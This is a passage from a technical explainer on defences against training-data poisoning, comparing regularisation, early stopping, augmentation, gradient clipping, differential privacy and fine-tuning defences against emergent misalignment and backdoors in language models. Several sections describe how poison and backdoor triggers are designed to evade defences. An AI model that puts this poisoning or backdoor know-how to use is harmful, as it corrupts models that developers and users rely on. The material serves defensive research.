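| 10% | 2.77 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

With 5% poison and no penalty, the model does worse than one that ignores its inputs. A penalty of 0.4 removes most of that error, but it doesn't help at 1% poison and does harm when there is none. The best penalty depends on the amount of poison, which the defender usually doesn't know.

### A dispute about linear classifiers

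An early test suggested that regularisation offers little protection. In *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) trained linear classifiers to detect malware in PDF files using counts of each of 114 keywords. They capped each count at 20, because otherwise an attacker could influence training without limit by adding keywords.

They compared three penalties. Ridge regression uses the L2 penalty. LASSO uses the L1 penalty, which is based on the sum of the weights' absolute values and sets many weights to exactly zero. The elastic net combines the L1 and L2 penalties.

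The attacker added up to 75 poisoned files to 300 clean ones, so that up to 20% of the training data was poisoned. The error rate rose from about 2% to 20% with LASSO, and by slightly less with ridge regression and the elastic net. Copying random training files and flipping their labels did much less harm. The attack worked about as well when the attacker had a similar dataset instead of the real training data.

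LASSO's choice of keywords was also unstable. With less than 5% poison, the keywords it chose overlapped with its original ones hardly more than a random selection would. Ridge regression was more stable. Xiao and colleagues suggest this is because it spreads its weight over more keywords, so each training file has less effect on any one of them.

Kearns and Li showed that, at a poisoning rate of 20%, no learner without trusted data can guarantee an error rate below 25%. An error rate of 20% therefore doesn't show that these penalties are unusually weak.

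Carnerero-Cano and colleagues object that the test kept the penalty's strength the same however much poison there was. Xiao and colleagues write only that they kept the best value from the whole range of strengths, so it is unclear whether they chose it again for each poisoning rate. If they didn't, they tested a defender who never reacts to the attack. In the sensor example, such a defender would choose a penalty of zero on clean data and keep it as the error rose to 2.77.

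### Letting the defender reset the penalty

In their 2023 study, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues gave the defender a trusted set and let the penalty change with the attack. The defender solves the usual bilevel problem with λ as the only setting, while the attacker chooses the poisoned examples *P* to increase the same trusted loss. Together they give a minimax problem:

$$\min_{\lambda}\;\max_{P}\;L_{\text{trusted}}\big(w^{*}(\lambda,P)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad w^{*}(\lambda,P)=\arg\min_{w}L_{\text{train}}(w,\lambda,P)$$

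As written, this formula has the defender choose the penalty first and the attacker respond to it. In practice, the defender sets the penalty after the data has been poisoned, which can only help the defender. An exact solution would therefore overstate the damage, if anything. But finding one is infeasible, so the researchers adjusted the penalty and the poison together in small steps, which may miss the strongest attack.

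The experiments used three tasks with two classes each: handwritten zeros and eights, pictures of trousers and pullovers, and photographs of aeroplanes and frogs. Each task had 5,000 training examples. The trusted set had 500 examples for the digits and clothes and 1,000 for the photographs.

To make the poison, the researchers copied training images, flipped their labels and altered the pixels to do as much harm as possible. They replaced between 0% and 35% of the training data with these images, working on 350 at a time. For the photographs, they adjusted more than a million pixel values at once. They repeated each experiment ten times with different random splits of the data.

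The results for logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, followed the same pattern on all three tasks:

| How the defender set the penalty | Test error without poison | Test error as poison increased |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Low | Rose sharply |
| Cross-validation on clean data, then fixed | Low | Rose sharply |
| Fixed at a very high value | Higher, especially on photographs | Rose moderately |
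| Learned on the trusted set | About as low as with no penalty | Rose moderately |

With a lot of poison, the learned penalty did about as well as the very strong one, without the strong penalty's loss of accuracy on clean data. L1 and L2 penalties gave similar protection, so LASSO's weakness in the earlier test may have come partly from how its penalty was set.

The learned penalty rose with the poisoning rate and then levelled off. The sensor example suggests why it can't keep rising. A stronger penalty reduces the weight the attacker has raised, but it also reduces the weight the model needs, and eventually the harm from the second effect outweighs the benefit of the first.

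In an earlier study by the same group, *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier on 32 points and added one poisoned point. Without a penalty, that one point could move the decision boundary a long way. The researchers then moved the point around and found that the best penalty was high where the point could do a lot of harm and low elsewhere.

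### Results for small neural networks

The 2023 study repeated the tests on networks with two hidden layers and about 25,000 to 199,000 weights. Regularisation helped these networks more than it helped logistic regression, probably because a flexible model gives the attacker more ways to distort the decision boundary.

The study reports error rates mainly as curves, so the exact values are hard to compare. In the 2020 study, a network learned to tell dogs from fish using 512 training images and 171 trusted ones. With almost no penalty, its error rate reached 12% when the attacker had poisoned 16.6% of the training images. With a learned penalty, the error rate rose moderately and stopped rising once about 10% of the training images were poisoned.

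The researchers also learned a separate penalty for each layer. The penalties on the later layers generally rose faster than the penalty on the first, which suggests that the attack mainly works by changing the later layers. With a lot of poison, the effect spread more evenly through the network. Using separate penalties didn't help the defender much, since a single penalty for the whole network gave almost the same test error.

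### Why a larger trusted set did not always help

When the penalty was learned on trusted data, a smaller trusted set gave a lower test error for digits and clothes but a higher one for photographs. The result for digits and clothes seems odd, because more trusted data should make the choice of λ more reliable.

This happens because the attacker in this study can see the trusted set and uses it to design the poison. A small set represents new data poorly, so the attacker may find poison that does harm on those 500 examples but less harm elsewhere. A larger set removes this problem. Without a regularisation penalty, the test error for digits and photographs was higher when the trusted set was larger. A defender who keeps the trusted set secret should therefore gain more from enlarging it than these results suggest.

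### What the study leaves open

The study didn't compare the learned penalty with training on the trusted set alone. Five hundred correct examples may well be enough to tell zeros from eights, and at 35% poison the 5,000 untrusted examples may do more harm than good. The results show that trusted data makes regularisation work better, but they don't show that tuning a penalty is the best use of that data. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues mention data hypercleaning as a more specialised alternative.

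The experiments also tested only indiscriminate attacks, which raise the overall error measured on the trusted set. A backdoor may leave the trusted loss unchanged, in which case the search for λ would choose about the same penalty strength as on clean data. All the models were tiny by current standards, and each task had only two classes.

In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) returned to the subject with attacks on regression models, which predict numbers. They first chose the penalty by cross-validation on clean data, but the result was so close to zero that they dropped the penalty. They didn't test a penalty learned on trusted data under attack, so the paper doesn't show whether the 2023 finding holds for regression. It does confirm that a penalty chosen before an attack may give almost no protection.

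Their attack keeps the poisoned examples close to the clean ones, which makes each example less harmful but harder to detect. Against this attack, several defences that don't use trusted data left the model worse than no defence. DUTI, which uses trusted examples to find wrong labels, did well in general but poorly on a dataset of house prices. This may be because it had only eight trusted examples there, compared with 48 to 296 on the other datasets.

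### Why cross-validation on poisoned data fails

Without trusted data, a defender usually can't rely on cross-validation to raise the regularisation penalty when poison appears, because the data held out for testing contains poison too.

In the sensor example with 5% poison, a penalty of 0.4 reduces the error on clean data from 1.19 to 0.17. But cross-validation also counts the poisoned examples, whose target is 10. Without a penalty, the model predicts about 3.4 for them, and with the penalty it predicts about 0.9. The measured errors are

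$$\begin{aligned}\lambda=0:&\quad 0.95\times1.19+0.05\times(10-3.45)^2\approx3.3\\ \lambda=0.4:&\quad 0.95\times0.17+0.05\times(10-0.92)^2\approx4.3\end{aligned}$$

Cross-validation therefore selects the model without a penalty, although its error on clean data is seven times as high. More data would not change this, because the test parts would still contain poisoned examples. A trusted set contains only clean data, so choosing the penalty with the lowest error on that set gives 0.4.

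Random label noise is much less of a problem for choosing a penalty. Suppose 20% of labels in a ten-class task are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over the other classes. A model with a true accuracy of *a* then has an expected accuracy of 0.8*a* + 0.2(1 − *a*)/9 on held-out data with the same noise. This rises with *a*, so the model that scores best on the noisy data is probably also the best on clean data. Trusted data matters more when the errors follow a pattern, and most when an attacker has chosen the pattern.

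### How early stopping keeps out noise

Early stopping works when the model learns the real pattern faster than it memorises the errors. For a linear model trained with squared error, training along different directions in the data proceeds at different speeds. After *t* steps of size *a*, the model has fitted this share of whatever lies along a direction of strength *s*:

$$1-(1-as)^t$$

Suppose the real pattern lies along a direction of strength 1, because thousands of examples share it, and the label errors lie along directions of strength 0.01. With a step size of 0.1, the model has learned 99.5% of the pattern after 50 steps and fitted only 5% of the errors. After 5,000 steps it has fitted over 99% of the errors too.

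An L2 penalty has a similar effect on the same directions. A fully trained model with penalty λ keeps a share *s*/(*s* + λ) of each. With λ = 0.2, it keeps 5% of the errors, the same as early stopping after 50 steps, but only 83% of the pattern. Early stopping is better in this case, but neither method can remove errors that lie along strong directions. An attacker who gives many poisoned examples the same feature creates a strong direction, and the model learns it early.

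### A guarantee under label noise

*Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019) proves that early stopping can completely remove the effect of wrong labels under certain conditions. The inputs must fall into tight clusters of roughly equal size, and all inputs in a cluster must share the same true label. The network has one hidden layer, which must be wide enough.

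Labels are numbers between −1 and 1, and δ is the smallest gap between the labels of two classes. If the share of wrong labels in every cluster is at most

$$\rho\le\frac{\delta}{8}$$

then, with high probability, the network gives the true label to every input in the clusters after a limited number of steps. This includes the training examples whose recorded labels are wrong.

With two classes labelled −1 and 1, the gap is 2, so up to 25% of the labels in each cluster can be wrong. With ten classes spaced evenly between −1 and 1, the gap is 2/9 and the limit falls to 2.8%. Networks tolerate far more wrong labels in experiments. When Li and colleagues replaced half of the MNIST labels with random ones, a network whose training was stopped early still recognised the true digit in nearly all of its training images.

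The errors don't have to be random, so the guarantee also holds against an attacker who chooses which labels to flip, as long as no cluster exceeds the limit. An attacker can easily break that condition. In the earlier example of 100,000 emails from 1,000 senders, suppose each sender's 100 emails form a cluster. The guarantee fails for a sender once the attacker flips 26 of those labels, which is 0.026% of the dataset.

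The guarantee also assumes that the attacker changes only labels. In a backdoor attack, the attacker can add images that share a trigger, and these may form their own cluster, in which the attacker has chosen every label. The network would learn that cluster as quickly as any other.

Li and colleagues also explain why memorising errors takes longer. If two almost identical inputs have different labels, the network has to turn a tiny difference in its input into a large difference in its output. They prove that its weights must then move far from their starting values, and that the distance grows as the two inputs become more alike. This suggests penalising the weights' distance from their starting values instead of their size, as developers also do when fine-tuning language models.

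### Choosing when to stop

The number of training steps given by the proof depends on how the clusters are arranged, which a defender won't know, so in practice the defender has to choose when to stop by measuring error on data outside the training set. This can work even if the held-out data has random label noise. For Baygorrea and Gomes's MNIST network with 20% wrong labels, the formula above predicts an accuracy on equally noisy held-out images of about 78% at the best pass and 69% after 200 passes, a decline the defender could easily see. But if the held-out data contains deliberate poison, a model would score better on it by learning the poison, and the same problem arises when the defender uses such data to choose λ.

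*Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025) proposes choosing when to stop training by tracking how the model's predictions on its own training examples change, which requires no held-out data. This may not work as well against poisoning, because an attacker's examples need not produce the same changes as random errors.

In the CIFAR-10 tests of *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025), networks at first predicted the wrong labels in their training data less and less often, and fitted them only later. A defender can't directly observe when this fitting begins without knowing which labels are wrong.

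### When early stopping no longer helps

The gains can be large for small networks, and were almost 12 percentage points in that MNIST experiment. But always stopping after six passes would reduce the same network's accuracy if the data were clean.

Recent results suggest that large networks gain much less. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová found that their deep convolutional networks did best after fitting every random label. Their main tests used neither weight decay nor data augmentation, so no other explicit regularisation explains the result. They saw the same behaviour in further tests with augmentation and a training schedule closer to normal practice. They propose the general hypothesis that large, accurate image networks don't benefit from early stopping, even with a lot of label noise.

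However, the hypothesis concerns random labels. In Ren and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, all the wrong labels were for a single class. Early stopping helped, but fine-tuning afterwards on 100 trusted images improved accuracy far more.

Early stopping is also a poor defence against backdoors. The backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted with 500 documents appeared so early that a developer would have to leave about three-quarters of the training data unused to avoid them.

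Stopping early also has a cost for rare cases, since networks learn hard but correctly labelled examples late.

### Strong data augmentation

Data augmentation doesn't reduce the share of poisoned examples, because it makes altered copies of them too, and a mislabelled photograph is still mislabelled after it is mirrored. It can help when the poison depends on exact image details that the alterations disturb.

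In 2020 Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suggested that data augmentation would make models more stable, because poisoning the same share of a larger dataset had done less harm in earlier work. They expected augmentation to be less effective against targeted attacks and backdoors, but they didn't test either prediction.

Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020) did test this, in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, and got more encouraging results. They used Mixup, which blends two images and their labels, and CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to the areas. Both made poisoning and backdoor attacks much less effective. CutMix greatly weakened a backdoor while raising validation accuracy by 9%. A gain that large suggests that the model without CutMix was poorly regularised,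 so a defender who already uses good augmentation should expect a smaller benefit.

Suppose an attacker puts a small patch in the corner of some photographs and labels them "dog". If CutMix covers 40% of such a photograph with a rectangle from a cat picture, the label becomes 60% dog and 40% cat. Sometimes the rectangle hides the patch, and sometimes CutMix pastes the patch into a picture of something else, whose label is mostly not "dog". This makes the patch a less reliable sign of "dog", so the network is less likely to learn it.

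This depends on the trigger. A faint pattern spread over the whole image would survive cutting better than a patch in one corner. An attacker who knows which augmentation the defender uses can also design poison that survives it.

Unlike an overly strong weight penalty, augmentation can improve accuracy on clean data, but it can also introduce label errors. For example, if the only sign of disease in a scan is a small spot and augmentation crops it out, the scan keeps a label that is now wrong. Rare cases that depend on small details are most at risk of this error.

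### Clipping gradients and adding noise

A weight penalty limits the model as a whole, whereas gradient clipping limits each example directly. Before each training step, the defender computes a separate gradient for every example in the batch. If example *i* has a gradient *g*ᵢ longer than a chosen limit *C*, the defender shortens it to *C*. The defender then averages the gradients and adds random noise:

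$$\bar g=\frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i\,\min\Big(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\Big)+\text{noise}\right)$$

where *B* is the number of examples in the batch. Suppose 99 clean examples have gradients of length 1 that all point the same way, and one poisoned example has a gradient of length 50 that points the opposite way. Without clipping, the poison cancels about half of the clean examples' effect. With *C* = 1, it cancels about 1%.

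Clipping does nothing if the poisoned example's gradient is already below the clipping limit. The 2026 regression study offers some evidence of this problem from a related method, the Huber loss, which behaves like squared error for small errors but stops the gradient from growing with the error once the error is large. It performed poorly on three of the four datasets. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues point out that many defences assume poisoned examples are outliers and fail when an attacker keeps them close to the clean data.

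Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) tested clipping with noise more directly in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*. They found that the gradients of poisoned examples tended to be larger than those of clean examples and pointed in different directions. Clipping and noise made models more robust to indiscriminate attacks and raised the number of poisoned examples that a targeted attack needed. One strong indiscriminate attack still succeeded, but they considered it unrealistic.

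The noise was often too weak to give a meaningful mathematical guarantee, but the method still helped. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from clipping, or from noise well below the level the theory requires.

### What differential privacy guarantees

With enough noise, clipping gives a guarantee that holds for every kind of poison, including backdoors and clean-label attacks. The guarantee comes from differential privacy, which computer scientists developed to stop published results from revealing personal data. A training method is ε-differentially private if changing one training example can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of *e*^ε. An outcome can be any property of the trained model, such as whether it lets a particular spam email through.

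An attacker who changes *k* examples can do so one at a time, and each change multiplies the probability by at most *e*^ε. The total effect is therefore at most

$$\Pr[\text{outcome}\mid\text{poisoned data}]\;\le\;e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{outcome}\mid\text{clean data}]$$

Suppose ε is 0.1 and a model trained on clean data has a 1% chance of letting that spam email through:

| Examples the attacker changes | Largest possible factor | Largest possible chance of failure |
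|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 39 | 49 | 49% |
| 100 | about 22,000 | no limit |

The guarantee is strong against ten poisoned examples but worthless against a hundred. Keeping the same chance below 50% against 250 poisoned examples, the number that was enough for the gibberish backdoor, would require an ε below about 0.016. An attack with 100 examples won't necessarily succeed, because real attacks may fall far short of the bound.

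Clipping with noise usually satisfies a slightly weaker definition, which allows a small probability δ that the limit doesn't hold. This probability also grows with the number of poisoned examples.

The bound depends on the number of poisoned examples, *k*, not their share of the data, so larger datasets help the defender. One example in a million affects the average gradient less than one in a thousand, so less noise is needed to hide it. If the attacker poisons a fixed share of the data, however, *k* grows with the dataset and this advantage disappears.

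### What the guarantee costs

Noise disrupts training more in large models because the defender has to add it to the gradient for every weight. Suppose the noise on the summed gradient has a standard deviation of 1 for each of a million weights, and *C* = 1. The total noise then has a length of about 1,000. Averaging over a batch of 100 examples reduces this to 10, but the average of the clipped gradients can't be longer than 1. Training still works to some extent, because the noise partly cancels over many steps while the real pattern adds up. A batch of 10,000 reduces the noise to 0.1 but takes much more computation.

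Even with careful tuning, differentially private training lost about 14 percentage points of accuracy in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (De, Berrada and colleagues, 2022). The model reached 81.4% on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8 and no extra data, then the best result of its kind, while ordinary training reaches about 95%. Yet with ε = 8, a single poisoned example can in principle multiply the probability of an outcome by almost 3,000, so the bound guarantees almost no protection against poisoning.

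Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019) found in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* that clipping gradients and adding noise reduced accuracy much more for groups with few training examples. For instance, a model trained this way to classify faces by gender was much less accurate on Black faces than on white ones.

Some of this loss is unavoidable because the bound applies to genuine examples as well as poisoned ones. If a new kind of spam appears in only ten correctly labelled training emails and ε is 0.1, those emails can change the probability that the filter blocks it by a factor of at most 2.7. A filter that would have had a 1% chance of blocking this spam without them has at most a 2.7% chance with them.

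## Trusted examples versus penalties when fine-tuning language models

Fine-tuning usually starts with a language model that already behaves well. A defender can limit the harm from bad examples by penalising drift from this starting model, or by mixing in trusted examples of good behaviour. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on data that causes emergent misalignment in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*.

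The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on four sets of 5,400 bad answers: insecure code, and subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. They then asked each model eight open-ended questions in three formats, and used GPT-4o-mini to score the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

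The paper calls all of its defences regularisation, but adding safe examples gives the model new information instead of only restraining it.

### The defences

The first penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's predictions are from the original's. Training minimises

$$L_{\text{fine-tuning}}+\lambda D_{\text{KL}}\quad\text{where}\quad D_{\text{KL}}=\sum_v p(v)\ln\frac{p(v)}{p_0(v)}$$

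Here *p*(*v*) is the probability the new model gives to *v* as the next token, and *p*₀(*v*) is the original model's probability. The divergence is zero when the two models agree. Kaczér and colleagues calculated it on the fine-tuning examples themselves, so this defence needs a sound original model but no safe examples.

The second penalty, called LDIFS, adds the squared difference between the two models' internal activity at every fifth layer.

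Two other methods steer training away from a harmful character. Preventive steering adds an "evil" direction to the model's internal activity during training, so the weights don't have to move that way to fit the bad answers. Researchers find this direction by comparing the model's activity when it is prompted to be evil and when it is prompted to be helpful. Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that it is an evil, malicious assistant. After training, the developer removes the added direction or the instruction.

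The safe examples came from WildGuardMix, a mostly synthetic dataset, and consisted of harmless requests with ordinary answers. In the main tests, the researchers added 5%, or about 270 examples. They either chose these at random or picked those with the highest score

$$s=\frac{\bar L_{\text{misaligned}}-L_{\text{aligned}}}{L_{\text{aligned}}+\varepsilon}$$

where *L*_aligned is the example's loss under the original model, and the other loss is its average under three deliberately misaligned models. The small constant ε stops examples with an unusually low loss from dominating the ranking. If an answer has a loss of 1.0 under the original model and 1.5 under the misaligned ones, it scores about 0.5. An answer with losses of 2.0 and 2.2 scores only 0.1, so it says less about what separates good models from bad ones.

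To defend against bad legal advice, the researchers used models misaligned by the code, medical and security data. The method therefore doesn't need examples of the attack it will face, but it does need known bad data of some kind. Many of the top-scoring answers were refusals, and the researchers removed these because they made the model's general answers less coherent.

### Results on harmful data

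The table shows how often the 7-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers to the general questions:

| Defence | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 25.3% | 19.8% | 26.3% |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0.4% | 2.2% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Feature penalty | 3.6% | 26.8% | 20.2% | 24.4% |
| Preventive steering | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 1.9% | 16.5% | 9.8% | 17.9% |
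| 5% random safe data | 0.6% | 2.3% | 4.4% | 1.4% |
| 5% selected safe data | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 1.3% |

Each figure comes from a single training run. For the same KL setting on legal data, the paper reports 2.2% in its main results and 3.0% in a comparison of penalty strengths, so differences of about one percentage point mean little. The KL penalty and the selected data both removed most of the misalignment, and it isn't clear which was better.

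The feature penalty had almost no effect. Results hardly changed when the researchers varied its strength by a factor of 100, so even the strongest setting may have been too weak to restrain the model.

The KL penalty and the safe data differed more in their side effects. These are the results on legal data at several strengths, with the last column showing harmful answers to new legal questions:

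| Defence | Misaligned, general | Incoherent, general | Misaligned, legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| KL, λ = 0.01 | 23.5% | 10.3% | 22.1% |
| KL, λ = 0.1 | 3.0% | 1.8% | 9.2% |
| KL, λ = 0.3 | under 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| 5% random safe data | 2.3% | 20.0% | 21.2% |
| 20% random safe data | 0.7% | 33.4% | 19.6% |
| 5% selected safe data | 0.8% | 15.0% | 21.7% |
| 20% selected safe data | 0.7% | 12.6% | 20.4% |

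Models trained with safe data gave many more incoherent answers than those trained with the KL penalty. Much of the incoherence came from the bad legal data, since incoherent answers were just as common with no defence. But random safe data could add to it. On security data, 5% random safe data raised the rate of incoherent answers from 19.4% to 26.1%. Incoherent answers can't count as misaligned, so a model that gives many of them can seem better aligned than it is. The effect is small here. With 5% selected data, misalignment would be 0.9% instead of 0.8% if only coherent answers were counted.

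The last column matters most to a defender against poisoning. Kaczér and colleagues count it as a success when the model still learns the narrow task, because a company that sells fine-tuning doesn't want to block its customers' training. But if the bad legal advice is poison, the defender doesn't want the model to learn it. Selected safe data hardly reduced the bad legal advice, while the KL penalty more than halved it.

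The KL penalty also did relatively better on the 32-billion-parameter model. Without a defence, misalignment was 40.8% on legal data, 35.4% on medical and 40.8% on security. The KL penalty reduced these rates to 5.8%, 2.5% and 2.9%, while using 5% selected data reduced them to 4.0%, 7.9% and 5.7%. Selected examples no longer had a clear advantage over random ones, which gave 3.2%, 11.3% and 5.3%. Increasing the selected data to 20% brought all three rates below 1.5%.

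Some of the incoherence seems to come from training on another model's writing. When the original 32-billion-parameter model wrote the answers in the safe examples itself, 1.7% of general answers were incoherent after training on legal data, compared with 7.6% for ordinary random examples. The same change helped the smaller model less.

### Effects on useful tasks

A defence that stops the model from learning anything new would also prevent misalignment, so Kaczér and colleagues also tested the defences on harmless tasks. One was arithmetic with altered symbols, and in its first version "+" means multiply and "×" means add, so 4 + 2 is 8. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's score from 0% to 30%. The score stayed at 0% with the KL penalty and reached 36% with selected safe data.

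The KL penalty also prevented learning in two harder versions, where ordinary fine-tuning scored 34% and 38%. With normal symbols, the model scored 48% with the penalty and 37% after ordinary fine-tuning. These were single runs too. The selected data's six-point lead over ordinary fine-tuning is probably due to chance, because the selected data was about two points behind in the next version.

The KL penalty didn't lower the score on a more realistic task, answering questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The model scored 0% before fine-tuning, 41.6% after ordinary fine-tuning, 44.6% with the KL penalty and 40.3% with selected data. When the researchers repeated ordinary fine-tuning five times, the scores typically varied by 0.7 points, so the KL penalty's 3-point gain may be real, but they ran the KL version only once.

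They also trained a smaller model on school mathematics by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and receives a reward for good ones. The results are averages over three runs. Accuracy rose from 66% to 91% both without a defence and with 5% random safe data, and to 88% with a KL penalty of 0.1. With a penalty of 1.0, it fell to 61%. Preventive steering, which had worked well against misalignment, lowered it to 38% at the strength used in the main tests.

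### Why penalties and examples work differently

A KL penalty resists every change in the model's predictions on the fine-tuning data, whether harmful or useful. The resistance is strongest where the original model was confident. Suppose there are two possible answers and the new task requires the model to give one of them a probability of 90%. The divergence is 1.8 if the original probability of that answer was 10%, and 5.9 if it was 0.1%.

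The altered arithmetic is like the second case, because the original model assigns almost all the probability to 6 as the answer to 4 + 2. In the Faroese task, the answer is in the passage, and the model can already extract answers from passages in other languages, so it probably has less to unlearn.

This doesn't fully explain the score of 0%. With λ = 0.1, a divergence of 5.9 adds only 0.59 to the loss, while learning the new answer lowers the ordinary loss by 6.8. If training averages both terms over tokens in the same way, the penalty should slow learning but not stop it. The penalty's strength depends on how the training program adds up the divergence, so that choice may partly explain the failure.

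Safe examples let the model change on the new task as long as it still behaves well on those examples. Kaczér and colleagues think emergent misalignment appears when adopting a bad character is the easiest way to fit the bad answers. For example, if behaving harmfully everywhere gives a loss of 1.00 on bad legal answers, and behaving harmfully only on legal questions gives 1.05, training favours harmful behaviour everywhere.

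Now add 5% safe examples, on which the generally harmful model has a loss of 3.0 and the narrowly harmful one a loss of 1.0. The average losses become

$$\frac{1.00+0.05\times3.0}{1.05}\approx1.10\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1.05+0.05\times1.0}{1.05}\approx1.05$$

Training now favours the narrow change, which explains why a few safe examples can prevent general misalignment but do not remove the bad legal advice.

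### Limiting the damage on trusted examples

A defender can combine the two approaches by limiting drift only on trusted examples. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, require that

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{\ell_i(w)-\ell_i(w_0)>\tau\}\le\alpha$$

where ℓᵢ is the loss on safe example *i*, *w*₀ are the original weights and *w* the new ones. The left side is the share of safe examples whose loss has risen by more than τ. They set τ to 0.1 and α to 5%.

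A limit on the average increase in loss could be met even if some behaviour got much worse. If the loss rises by 0.9 on ten of 100 safe examples and stays the same on the rest, the average rises by only 0.09, but those ten examples break the per-example limit.

A count of violations changes in jumps, so training can't follow its gradient. Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with a stricter, smoother measure, in which a rise of 0.05 counts as half a violation, 0.1 as one and 0.6 as six. If the next training step would increase this measure too fast, they change the step as little as needed to prevent this. Otherwise, they leave the step unchanged.

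They tested the method on three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, using 1,000 fine-tuning examples, half of them harmful. They report that it consistently did better than earlier defences. The method used 5,000 safe examples, far more than the 270 in Kaczér and colleagues' main tests. The safe examples, the harmful examples and the test prompts all came from one dataset, BeaverTails, so the trusted set covered the attack unusually well.

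### Misbehaviour that safe examples leave behind

Safe examples may protect a model only in situations that resemble them, as the experiment with poisoned fish recipes suggested. In another experiment, reported in *Conditional misalignment*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned.

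The researchers then told the model to write its answers as Python strings, a format that resembles the insecure code in the training data. When that code made up 90% of the data, 25.0% of the answers were misaligned, and when it made up 20%, the rate was still 22.3%. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 43.3% and 31.2%.

Inoculation prompting had a similar weakness. GPT-4.1 models inoculated with an "evil assistant" instruction later gave misaligned answers when given some harmless instructions, such as to be truthful.

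### Low-rank fine-tuning as a restraint

Kaczér and colleagues trained their models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which developers use mainly to save memory. LoRA freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. For example, a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, the correction is the product of a 4,096 × 8 matrix and an 8 × 4,096 matrix, so LoRA learns only 65,536 numbers for that layer.

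This restraint doesn't prevent emergent misalignment, which appeared at rank 32 in every undefended model above. Kaczér and colleagues cite earlier work that produced it at rank 1.

LoRA's effect on other kinds of poisoning depends on the attack. In *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BERT-large, an older language model, on six two-class tasks. LoRA usually lost more accuracy than full fine-tuning when they flipped labels at random, but it resisted a planted backdoor better on most tasks, by up to 30% on some. Raising LoRA's rank made the model more robust to flipped labels but more vulnerable to the backdoor.

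Liang and colleagues argue that a low-rank correction has less capacity to learn a separate rule about the trigger, but also produces an oversimplified boundary between classes, which wrong labels can distort more. Their experiments can't isolate the effect of rank, because they used a learning rate ten times as high for low-rank training as for full fine-tuning and high-rank LoRA.

LoRA can also protect a backdoor that is already in the starting model. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, explain why fine-tuning a poisoned model on clean data with LoRA often leaves the backdoor working. For a linear classifier, they prove that the correction overrides the trigger if the defender scales it by more than

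$$s^{*}=\frac{\rho_{\text{bd}}}{\rho_{\text{cl}}-\rho_{\text{tr}}}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{\text{pre}}}{\sigma_{\Delta}}$$

In the first fraction, ρ_bd measures how strongly the original weights favour the attacker's label when the trigger is present. The correction's support for the right label on clean inputs is ρ_cl, and ρ_tr limits how much the trigger can change that support. The second fraction compares the maximum strength of the original weights with that of the correction.

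Suppose these three values are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, and the original weights are ten times as strong as the correction. The correction would then have to be ten times larger to guarantee that it overrides the trigger. Luong and Chen found that LoRA's corrections were much weaker than the original weights in every layer they measured. Like the KL penalty, LoRA therefore works best when the starting model is sound.

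### Selecting fine-tuning data with a safe reference set

A defender can use safe examples to decide which untrusted examples to leave out, instead of adding the safe examples to the training data. *SEAL* (2024) treats this as a bilevel optimisation problem and learns a selection that gives the fine-tuned model a low loss on a safe dataset. *GradShield* (2026) scores each example by the inner product of its gradient with the gradient of a safety score on held-out prompts, much as Ren and colleagues did to weight images. It then excludes the examples most likely to make the model less safe.

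Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, made gradient filtering practical for a full fine-tuning dataset. They calculated each example's gradient only for the last four blocks of the network and compressed it. With eight graphics processors, they scored all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a public dataset, in about an hour. They removed the 20% whose gradients were most similar to those of known unsafe answers.

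The filter removed about 188,000 examples. Models trained on the remaining data were harder to attack with GCG, an automated search for text that makes a model comply with harmful requests. The attack's success rate fell by up to 22% compared with training on the full dataset, and the models kept most of their other abilities. The filter worked better than asking a language model to judge each example, because many of the removed examples looked harmless, such as failed attempts to use software tools and arithmetic word problems.

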